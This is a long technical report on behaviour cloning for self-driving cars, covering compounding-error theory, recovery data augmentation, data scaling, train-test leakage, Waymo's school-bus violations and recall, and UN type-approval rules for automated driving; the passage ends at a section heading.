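A learned policy's deviations from its demonstrator can grow exponentially, even when the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances fade if nobody acts. In the worst case, the policy's error after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the lowest error achievable on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps. In unstable systems it can be 2^T, or about a thousand over ten steps, whatever the training method.

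The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Let x be a deviation in a direction in which the demonstrator never strays, and suppose the policy responds to it with a correction of a times x. For one version of the example, once the policy copies the demonstrator in the directions that the recordings do cover, the deviation one step later is

(1.5 + a)x in system A, and (−0.875 + a)x in system B

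The demonstrator would remove the deviation in one step, using a = −1.5 in system A and a = 0.875 in system B. Since the recordings contain no deviations, the developer can't tell which correction is right, and using either in the wrong system more than doubles the deviation. With the best compromise, a = −0.3125, the deviation still grows by 19% per step in both systems, or about a thousandfold in 40 steps.

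This doesn't mean that cloned steering will fail on a real car. The proof assumes that the developer doesn't know how the system responds to its controls, while carmakers know much about how cars respond to steering. The 1.05^T result also covers only simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and add either no randomness or the same amount in every state. In simulations of a stable example built for the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues did better with action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, and with diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise. Plain cloning got worse at the task during training even as its error on held-out data fell. Random actions beat every learned policy, which shows how artificial the example is.

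Developers can also divide steering angles into a limited number of bins, so that exact agreement becomes possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the error then grows no faster than the square of the run's length if the system is stable in a particular sense and the policy is smooth enough. This bound is far better than exponential growth but worse than the linear growth that Foster and colleagues found for discrete actions.

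### What this means for a set of demonstrations

The results of Foster et al. and Simchowitz et al. are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what a policy can copy exactly. A developer can reasonably collect more complete runs from consistent drivers when the policy chooses among a few manoeuvres, but the variety of states in the recordings matters more when the policy controls steering and braking directly.

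Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the error from plain cloning grows only linearly with the length of the run if the demonstrator's states are spread widely enough at every step and the demonstrator corrects deviations. Adding small random disturbances to the controls can produce this spread, and the recordings then include the corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also treats such exploratory data as a remedy. By this standard, a skilled driver who repeats the same clean line around a closed course produces some of the least useful data for learning to steer. Experiments must determine whether deliberate corrections work better in practice than additional everyday driving.

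All of these guarantees assume that the policy starts from the same kinds of situation as the demonstrator, in surroundings that respond the same way. They limit the harm from the policy's own mistakes, but not the harm from differences between a test track and a street. A policy trained only with foam child dummies at a proving ground may be outside its demonstrations as soon as it encounters a real child, before it has made any mistake.

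## Staged, corrective and everyday demonstrations as training data

Developers can take demonstrations from everyday operation, staged scenes or corrections. Everyday recordings show real streets and real people, but they contain few emergencies and hardly any recoveries from mistakes. Developers can stage the missing situations, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin, but each scene takes time to set up, so staged recordings usually contain only a few variants of each situation. Developers can get corrections by having a person take over when a policy goes wrong, or by altering a recording so that the car appears to be in the wrong place.

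### Altering recordings to teach recovery

Developers were altering recordings by about 1990. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. He first trained it on 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took a computer about six hours to generate. With that training, ALVINN could follow a single-lane path at 3.5 mph. Scenes of multilane roads would have been far harder to generate, so he trained the network on a person's driving instead.

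The human driver stayed in the middle of the road, so the network never saw how to get back there. Pomerleau's software therefore made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, and gave each copy a steering direction that would bring the van back. The training set held 200 images, and each new image replaced an older one with a similar steering direction so that a long straight stretch did not displace the images of curves. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 mph.

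Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016) applied the same idea to public roads in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Two extra cameras recorded the road from either side of the car's true position, and software simulated views from other shifts and rotations. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. After training on about 72 hours of driving, the network steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns. A person therefore had to take over about once every five minutes, if each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation.

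A policy trained on shifted images learns to return to its lane but not to avoid other road users. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a policy at Waymo on about 60 days of continuous driving and found that it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. Its input was a drawing of the scene from above, which the team could easily redraw with the car elsewhere. They moved the car by up to half a metre in the middle of a recorded path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the team added penalties for both. They weighted altered examples a tenth as much as real ones so that the policy would not learn to drive erratically.

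The team then tested five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Training | Recovered from a bad starting position | Hit a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 0% | About half |
| Altered paths added | 50% | About half |
| Penalties added as well | 50% | About half |
| Penalties, with less weight on copying the driver | 100% | About half |
| Penalties, with copying switched off for a random half of the examples | 100% | 10% |

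Training on altered paths alone taught the policy some recovery but did not stop it from hitting parked cars. The recovery test displaced the car in much the same way as the training data did, so the perfect scores show that the policy had learned to recover from this kind of displacement, but not that it could recover from a skid.

### More hours of ordinary driving

When everyday recordings contain too few unusual moments, collecting more recordings may not help. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a simulator. A program that knew the exact position of every road user drove around one small town, and the team trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of its driving. In most tests the policies trained on 10 hours did best, particularly in dense traffic and in a new town or new weather.

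The training town had only 2.9 km of road. At an average of 20 km/h, a car would cover each stretch nearly 700 times in 100 hours, so most of the additional driving repeated what the policy had already seen. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary for the next moment, so the policies learned to stay stopped, and with more training data, a larger share of runs failed because the car never moved off. The results also depended on the random starting values used in training. Of two policies trained on the same data with different starting values, one crashed more and the other stopped too much.

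Much larger and more varied collections have given better results. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles in several cities. They removed duplicates and sampled short segments from nearly six million drives. As they increased the computing power C used for training, the number of failed simulated drives fell along a curve of the form

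failures = a × C^(−b) + K

where a and b are positive constants and K is the number of failures that would remain however large C became. A tenfold increase in computing power was best spent on a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data.

The constant K matters for safety because it could partly reflect situations that seldom occur in ordinary driving. But Baniodeh and colleagues could not establish the cause of a similar constant in their prediction error, and suggest limited data, overlapping examples or missing sensor information as possible causes. They also count a drive as a failure if the policy travels much farther or much less far than the human driver, so fewer failures doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

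The Waymo studies differ on whether more accurate prediction goes with better driving. On ordinary recordings, the full version of ChauffeurNet predicted the driver's path less accurately than the version trained by imitation alone, but it drove far better. In Baniodeh and colleagues' study, prediction and simulated driving improved together. They point out that earlier studies compared different designs, while theirs changed only the scale of one design. A developer who enlarges a single design can therefore use prediction error as a rough guide to progress. But prediction error on ordinary recordings is a poor guide to whether altered or staged data will help, since ChauffeurNet's altered data helped the car recover from positions those recordings don't contain.

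Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained NVIDIA policies on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. According to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a later paper, their results improved roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, both on recordings and in simulated driving. Each doubling therefore produced roughly the same gain, but the last one required 4,096 new hours. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data and lane changes 3%, so at those shares the last doubling added about 3,760 hours of lane keeping and 120 hours of lane changes.

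Gains from more data can also level off early. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that behaviour cloning in another simulator approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's collection has almost 60 million segments, so when more data stops helping must depend partly on the model, the data and the test.

### Choosing the rare moments

A developer can search existing recordings for unusual situations instead of recording more of everything. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a public Waymo dataset, shows how rare these situations are. From about 7 million miles of driving, an automated search kept 6,888 miles (0.1%), and human reviewers rejected about 70% of what it found, leaving roughly 2,000 miles (0.03%). The dataset includes complicated junctions, close encounters with pedestrians and scenes that are difficult for sensors to interpret.

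Driving scenes can be rare without being dangerous. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. The paper uses an older public dataset as a reference for what is common, and counts night driving as rare because 88% of scenarios take place in daylight. The training portion has 500 scenarios, or only 75 minutes of driving. That may be useful for adjusting a policy that already drives well, but it is very little data for learning to handle so many kinds of situation.

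The evidence favours adding rare scenes to ordinary ones. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) divided about 30,000 hours of real driving into 23 scenario types and found that adding examples of particular rare types was more efficient than enlarging the whole dataset.

Training only on the hardest scenes can backfire. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) ranked ten-second segments from more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving by how likely Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss in each. They then trained cloned policies on different parts of the ranking. A simulated run failed if the car hit something or left the road.

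| Training data | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 9.74% | 4.35% |
| Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% |
| Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% |

The policy trained on the hardest 1% did worse than the one trained on the hardest 10%, even in the hardest scenes. This may be partly because the first policy had about 40,000 segments to learn from instead of 400,000, but it also saw less of the ordinary driving that makes up most of any trip. A developer who adds staged emergencies to a training set therefore has to check that the policy still drives well the rest of the time.

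Lu and colleagues improved on cloning by combining it with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions in simulation and receives a score for the results. The score penalised the policy for getting too close to other road users or the edge of the road. When trained on the hardest 10% of scenes, the policy failed in 2.59% of the hardest 1%, less than half the rate for cloning. The 38% reduction the team reports is relative to MGAIL, a stronger imitation method that lets the policy drive in simulation during training. MGAIL failed in 4.21% of the same scenes.

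Despite this improvement, the combined method failed more often than MGAIL over all scenes (2.81% against 2.45%). Its policy also covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers did, compared with 98% for cloning, and a car that travels less far in ten seconds meets fewer hazards. The simulation may have inflated the policy's failure rate, because other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react. In 15 of 40 failures that the team classified, the car had departed from the recording and another road user then ran into it.

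### Takeovers and generated scenes

A safety driver's takeover shows a situation the policy actually got into and what a person did next. Unlike a demonstrator in DAgger, the driver can feel the car respond. The developer must remove the seconds before the takeover from the demonstrations, or the next policy will learn to copy the mistake. Safety drivers also try to act early, so the recordings often show how to avoid trouble but not how to get out of it. An operator supervising a robot arm, by contrast, can safely wait until a grasp slips and then show how to recover.

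Takeovers supply very little data. Suppose a safety driver takes over once every 1,000 miles and each correction lasts ten seconds. Over 100,000 miles, or 4,000 hours at 25 mph, the developer collects 100 corrections totaling about 17 minutes. The developer has to give them extra weight in training, or they will have little effect compared with the ordinary driving. Corrections also become rarer as the policy improves, and a retrained policy may fail in new places where the old corrections don't help.

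Software can generate many more scenes than a crew can stage, but those scenes may vary little. A thousand versions of one recorded cut-in with different weather and paint colours still show the same driver making the same move. Such versions can still correct a particular weakness. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their policies reacted better to vehicle models and colours that were common in the training data, and repainting the cars in existing scenes might reduce that difference. To teach a policy about a driver who brakes halfway through a cut-in, the developer has to generate different behaviour, and the result is only as realistic as the generator's model of drivers.

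### Variety in robot manipulation

People stage nearly all demonstrations for robot arms, because robots do little everyday work that a developer could record. An operator puts a cup on a table, guides the arm to pick it up, puts the cup back and starts again. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) shows that repeating this in one room, though the easiest way to get a large dataset, is a poor use of the operator's time.

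The study varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. Performance with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in training. Once each place or object had enough demonstrations, adding more had very little effect. A team with time for 1,000 demonstrations would probably do better to record 25 in each of 40 kitchens than 500 in each of two. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data to train policies on two tasks, and these policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with unfamiliar objects.

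The result shows that an afternoon of staged demonstrations can prepare a policy for places it has never seen. But the policy still failed about one time in ten, and the study measured task success, not harm. The result may also apply only partly to driving. A team can move a robot arm to another kitchen in minutes, whereas a new street with new drivers, signs and habits takes much more time and money to stage. For driving, everyday recordings are a cheaper source of variety, and staging is more useful for rare events.

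### When a training scene becomes a test

Once a developer has trained a policy on a staged scene, passing that scene is no longer independent evidence that the policy is safe, because it may have learned to recognise the staging instead of the danger.

ALVINN learned to rely on a misleading cue from unstaged driving. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, and it then drove well in the same direction. When he sent it back the other way, it swerved from side to side. The edges of the road were indistinct, so the network had relied on the ditch, which was now on the left. More runs in the original direction would not have revealed this problem.

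A tester can check for memorised cues by changing only the cause of an action. Bansal and colleagues ran 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles. The driving policy behaved correctly in all of them, so it was responding to the signs and vehicles rather than just stopping at memorised places.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem on a larger scale. Baniodeh and colleagues cut 30-second recordings into 16-second examples that start 1.5 seconds apart, so neighbouring examples share 14.5 seconds. If a developer randomly assigned 96% of such examples to training and the rest to testing, more than 99% of test examples with a neighbour on each side would have at least one neighbour in the training set.

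Test scenes that nearly duplicate training scenes can inflate a policy's score considerably. Suppose 80% of test scenes have a near-duplicate in training, and a policy passes 99% of those but only 80% of the new ones. Its overall score is about 95%, so the developer would report a failure rate of about 5%, when the rate in new scenes is 20%.

Codevilla and colleagues tested a policy both in its training conditions and in a different town with different weather to measure how much familiar surroundings can inflate its results.

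| Traffic | Success in training conditions | Success in new town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

In regular traffic, the failure rate rose from 17% to 44%. The policy had seen neither set of test runs before, so the town and weather also had to be new for the tests to reveal the higher failure rate.

### Holding out places, props and operators

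An independent test must not contain anything the policy might have memorised in training. Lu and colleagues put all recordings from one vehicle on one day into the same set, so no single drive appeared in both training and testing. But all the driving took place in San Francisco, so the policy could still be tested at a junction that was in its training data.

Naumann and colleagues split their driving data by location. They divided the map into cells and linked each driving session to every cell it passed through. Sessions that shared a cell, directly or through a chain of other sessions, formed a group, and they put each whole group into the training, validation or test set. They also kept the mix of road types, speeds and daylight similar across the three sets, so that a difference in score would not simply reflect harder conditions. Some groups were so large that it was difficult to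 reach the intended shares of 96%, 2% and 2%.

The same method often fails on staged recordings if a developer applies it only after recording. If one crew took the same two dummies to every track, all the recordings are linked and form a single group. The developer therefore needs to decide before recording which places, props and operators to reserve for testing.

Suppose a developer has ten places, ten props and five operators, which makes 500 possible combinations, and reserves two places, two props and one operator for testing. Training can then use 256 combinations, and four contain only reserved elements. The other 240 mix familiar and reserved elements, which helps to explain failures. If the policy handles a new dummy at a familiar track but not a familiar dummy at a new track, the change of place probably caused the failure.

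Whether a prop counts as new depends on what the policy could have learned from the props used in training. If the foam child wears a different coat but rides the same moving platform, the policy can still use the platform as a cue. A better prop to reserve for testing would come from another manufacturer and move by a different mechanism. Operators' habits can also become cues. One operator may always release the dummy at the same moment, or always swerve slightly before cutting in with the other car. In robot manipulation, an operator may always place the cup with its handle to the right.

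The number of reserved places limits what the test can show, however many runs the tester makes at each. If a policy passes at all four reserved places, the 95% upper bound on the share of places where it would fail is 53%. To bring the bound below 5%, the tester needs 59 reserved places without a failure, assuming that they are a random sample of the places where the system will operate.

Developers must choose whether to use events recorded on the road for training or testing. Waymo used recorded takeovers to extend its collision tests. If a developer instead trains a policy on such recordings, it fixes a known weakness but can no longer use them as the most realistic test of that weakness. To keep a test available, the developer can train on events from some districts and test on those from others, or stage new versions with different vehicles and people.

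Even a scene kept out of training can stop being an independent test if developers keep using it to choose between policies. In one comparison, Codevilla and colleagues reported the best of five training runs. If the test scores of five equally good policies vary by chance with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best score will be about six points too high on average. A developer can use one set of reserved places to choose a release, but needs a second, unused set to measure how safe that release is.

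## Waymo and school buses: arranged data collection and the service record

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the side. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in 2025 and early 2026. Midway through that period, a school district lined up some of its buses so that Waymo could record them. More violations followed, but they do not by themselves show that the arranged data failed.

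### From one video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

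The agency knew of only one incident but thought there had very likely been earlier ones. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, so they must have encountered many stopped school buses. It was very unlikely that the only failure was the one that reached the news.

The school district in Austin, Texas, Austin ISD, had cameras on all 519 of its buses, but its drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. The Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its existing footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. It found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Atlanta's school district had counted six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). None of these cars hit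 anyone, so a district without cameras might not have found any violations even if they had occurred.

Waymo assured Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since 5 November. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined.

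Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they appear, because the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, and all five violations happened by the 14th.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. The recall update gave priority to staying stopped and made other, unspecified changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

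This fault doesn't account for every known violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations either had another cause or had not been traced to this one. Atlanta's first cases came months before the faulty release. The update could therefore have fixed the fault completely while cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

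### The December session

In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, offered Waymo the use of his buses and parking lot. He told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that Waymo brought two cars, he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and his staff spent four hours doing whatever the company asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he said.

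Hafezizadeh described the session as a test of Waymo's software, while Waymo called it a "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". A test shows immediately whether the current software works, whereas recordings of lights can't change how any car drives until engineers use them to improve the software and install the new version.

The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. The latest were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Another followed on 14 January, and in March The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets.

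### A wrong answer from remote staff

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the violation of 12 January. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a bus stopped on an undivided five-lane street to pick up students, its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

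The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

These findings are preliminary and don't explain why the agent answered no. The picture may have been poor or out of date, or the agent may have been careless. The question also combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. Each explanation would need a different remedy.

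A session to record bus lights gives engineers images for improving how the car recognises active signals, but it would not test the remote staff who answer the car's requests for help. On 12 January the car had already stopped, and the mistake came from the person who answered its request. Neither the district nor Waymo has said that remote staff took part in the December session. Better recognition might still have helped indirectly. If the software had identified the lights with more confidence, the car might not have requested help, or might have been programmed to reject the answer.

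Waymo could test the link between the car and its agents by staging a stopped bus and letting the car send its question to agents on an ordinary shift who don't know the scene is staged. Some of the buses should have their lights off, because otherwise an agent who always answers yes would get a perfect score. The test would also need hundreds of questions, since agents who get one in 100 wrong would probably answer 50 without a mistake.

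Almost six weeks before this violation, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of its remote staff around stopped buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the company changes the interface those staff use (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 3 December 2025).

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later violations. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update, but it gives no counts.

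The two districts' figures suggest the opposite. The districts had counted 25 violations between them by that date, and Austin's total has since grown by only six. If NHTSA's total includes those 25, it must also include at least 26 later incidents, of which at least 20 are missing from Austin's count. The missing incidents may have happened in other cities, or Waymo may have reported them itself. Some may not have been ticketable offences, because the December request also covered cars that passed a bus just as its stop arm began to extend.

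Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that is right, chance is unlikely to explain the lack of citations. Austin's count rose by six in the roughly 13 school weeks between the fix and early March. At that rate, the district would have issued about nine more tickets over the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November.

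But violations can occur without citations. According to Waymo's recall report, the company's monitoring found the first known event caused by the September fault, which led to no citation. A more complete answer would give the number of passes that Waymo's monitoring has found since March, whether or not they were ticketed. The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two further recalls, over closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic.

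### Whether the arranged data failed

The case against the December data is that Waymo's cars passed more school buses after the company recorded it. Those violations count against the data only if the cars were running software that used it, and Waymo has not said publicly when, or whether, they were.

Waymo's statements suggest that the data came too late to affect the known violations in December and January. In mid-January a spokesperson said the company was still reviewing what it had learned. On 4 February Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that Waymo was working with the district to collect data on lighting patterns and was "incorporating those learnings into our systems" (Medill on the Hill, 2026).

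It would be just as hasty to conclude that the session caused the lack of citations since March, because Waymo may also have retrained its remote staff, reworded the question they receive, or changed the driving software in ways unrelated to lights. Waymo has not published a list of its changes.

The recordings also matched the known causes poorly. The recall concerned cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off too soon, and on 12 January a person gave a wrong answer to a car's request for help. Neither was simply a failure to see the lights, although uncertainty about them may have prompted the request. Seven buses from different manufacturers may include the main light patterns in Austin, but four hours in a parking lot can't include every kind of weather, or a bus half hidden by a lorry on a busy street.

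Waymo could measure what the recordings contributed by training one version of its software with them and another without, then testing both on buses excluded from training. This would show whether the cars had become better at recognising signals. To determine whether they had become safer around buses, an analyst would need the cause of each violation in service, the software version involved, and the number of buses encountered by cars running each version. NHTSA asked for the cause and software version for each incident, and for the number of stopped buses each vehicle had encountered, but not for a breakdown of that number by version.

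### How many buses the cars met

Without the number of encounters, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its cars fail when they meet a stopped bus. The nearest public figure is Peña's statement that the cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He did not say how many thousands, or whether the figure includes buses that are moving or have their lights off.

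The table shows how much this matters, assuming two violations a week nationwide. That figure is invented, and is slightly above the 1.5 a week that Austin alone recorded in autumn 2025.

| Encounters a week | Share in which the car must stop | Violations per required stop |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | All | 1 in 4,500 |
| 2,000 | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9,000 | One in ten | 1 in 450 |
| 2,000 | One in ten | 1 in 100 |

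All four rows are consistent with "thousands", yet the highest rate is 45 times the lowest. The number of violations is uncertain too, since it depends on which buses carry cameras.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents followed the fix has the same problem. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the ten school weeks before the fix and 60 in the thirty weeks after it, while the number of buses the cars met each week doubled. The failure rate per encounter would have fallen by 75%, even though most of the incidents came later. If the 60 later incidents had happened within ten weeks and weekly encounters had not grown, the rate would have risen by 50%. Waymo's mileage suggests that encounters did increase, since its cars drove nearly four million miles a week in the first half of 2026, about twice the figure NHTSA gave in October 2025.

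Comparing similar periods in one city avoids part of the problem. Austin counted 19 violations in about 12 weeks before the fix and six in about 13 school weeks after it, so the weekly rate fell by roughly 70%. If the underlying rate had not changed, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Unless Waymo's cars met far fewer buses that winter, something improved in Austin, and the November update is the most likely reason. Violations still occurred about once every two weeks after the update.

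### Human drivers and repeat violations

After the recall, Peña told KSAT that the update had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

Human drivers set a low standard. Austin's drivers used to pass stopped buses illegally 10,000 to 12,000 times a year, and still do about 7,000 times, according to Hafezizadeh. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Waymo's 24 violations by that date were a tiny share of the total, but its cars are also a tiny share of the traffic. Assuming the 7,000 violations cover a full year and Waymo's 24 cover about half of one, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

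Waymo also stresses that none of the violations led to a collision. Two dozen violations by careless people would probably not have led to one either. Passing vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States between 2014 and 2023, a period in which drivers in one city could pass buses illegally 10,000 times a year. With no collisions in 25 passes, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a pass ends in a collision is 11%. The most dangerous passes are those with children nearby, and there were few of these. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos from Austin, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. Waymo's low overall rate of pedestrian injuries is better evidence that its cars would brake for a child, though it comes mostly from other situations.

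The district's main complaint is that the violations continued. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of its police department, said that about 98% of people who received a ticket in the first semester did not get a second, but that "the Waymos were not learning".

The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that tickets change people's behaviour. If 700,000 people drive in the district, 7,000 tickets a year give the average driver about a 1% chance of getting one each year. Drivers who had already been ticketed were then more likely than average to get a ticket, since 2% of them got a second one within a semester, perhaps because they drive near buses every day. The comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because it counts the whole fleet as one offender even though the fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. Violations have fallen since the district installed the cameras,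 which is better evidence that tickets change people's behaviour. Hafezizadeh attributes the fall to fewer repeat offenders.

Pickford's point is stronger when applied to the company, because a software update can correct every car in the fleet, while a ticket corrects one person at most. Waymo knew about the problem by October, told the district in November that updates were in place, and kept its cars running during bus hours while violations continued. Each later violation showed that Waymo had not yet found or fixed every cause.

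Stopping Waymo's cars during bus hours, as the district asked, would have removed nearly all of the risk they posed around school buses while engineers looked for those causes. But some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, and human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. Whether children would have been safer depends on which group does this more often per stopped bus it encounters. Waymo refused the request without publishing the figures needed to compare them.

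## What certification accepts and when the evidence carries over

Vehicle makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers when NHTSA began asking how they behaved around school buses. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a maker first needs type approval, an authority's decision that a vehicle design meets the rules. The authority has to choose what evidence to accept about a system that may have no service record. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for making this decision about automated driving systems (ADS).

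The forum put the same requirements into two legal texts. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

### What the UN rules ask of each kind of evidence

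Under both texts, the maker must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The main claims are that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. A narrower claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at crosswalks in the rain. The maker could support it with thousands of simulated crossings, some runs on a wet track, and records of test drives in bad weather.

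The maker also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the system's life. The authority audits these procedures. The table lists the role of each kind of evidence, based on the forum's earlier guidelines on testing automated vehicles and the 2026 rules.

| Evidence | What it should show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The ADS copes with many variations of a scenario, including dangerous ones | The maker must first show that the simulator is credible |
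| Track tests | The real vehicle behaves as claimed in chosen scenarios, run after run | A track can reproduce only a few kinds of situation |
| Road tests | The ADS copes with real traffic in its operational design domain (ODD) | Nobody can repeat an encounter exactly |
| In-service reports | The claims still hold after release | The public already shares the road with the system |

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wrote in its comments on the draft that the requirements cover normal, critical and failure situations. They also cover the edge of the ODD, where the system may have to bring the car to a safe stop.

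After release, makers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, report significant and critical ones in more detail soon afterwards, and periodically describe wider trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objects that the draft's thresholds are too low. An injury counts if it needs "medical attention", which could include getting a plaster from a pharmacy, and damage counts if the car needs a tow. Jang found that operators of driverless cars have them towed after minor crashes, which supports the objection about towing. But low thresholds also reveal a worsening trend sooner, because they include events that happen often. The reports would be most useful if they graded events by severity and gave the mileage.

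### How a simulator proves credible

The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles already set criteria for simulators. It asks the maker to show five things about its simulation toolchain, the set of programs that together produce the result:

- capability, meaning what the tools can model and what risks their limits create;
- accuracy, meaning how closely their output matches real data;
- correctness, meaning whether the data and algorithms are sound;
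- usability, meaning whether the staff have the training and procedures to use them properly;
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether the tools suit this ADS and its ODD.

According to the Alliance, the UN draft's requirements for simulators are "extremely prescriptive" and extend to the qualifications of individual staff. The complaint has some merit, because well-qualified engineers can still build a simulator that misses real failures. Running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track is a more direct check than reviewing staff qualifications, but it covers only those scenarios. For other scenarios, an authority has to rely partly on how the maker built and maintains the tools.

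How accurate a simulator must be also depends on the claim. A simulator whose estimates of failure rates may be off by two percentage points is accurate enough to reject a system as poor as Autoware.Universe, but not to show that a good system crashes less often than people do. The maker therefore has to establish the simulator's accuracy separately for each claim that relies on it.

### What an assessor may repeat

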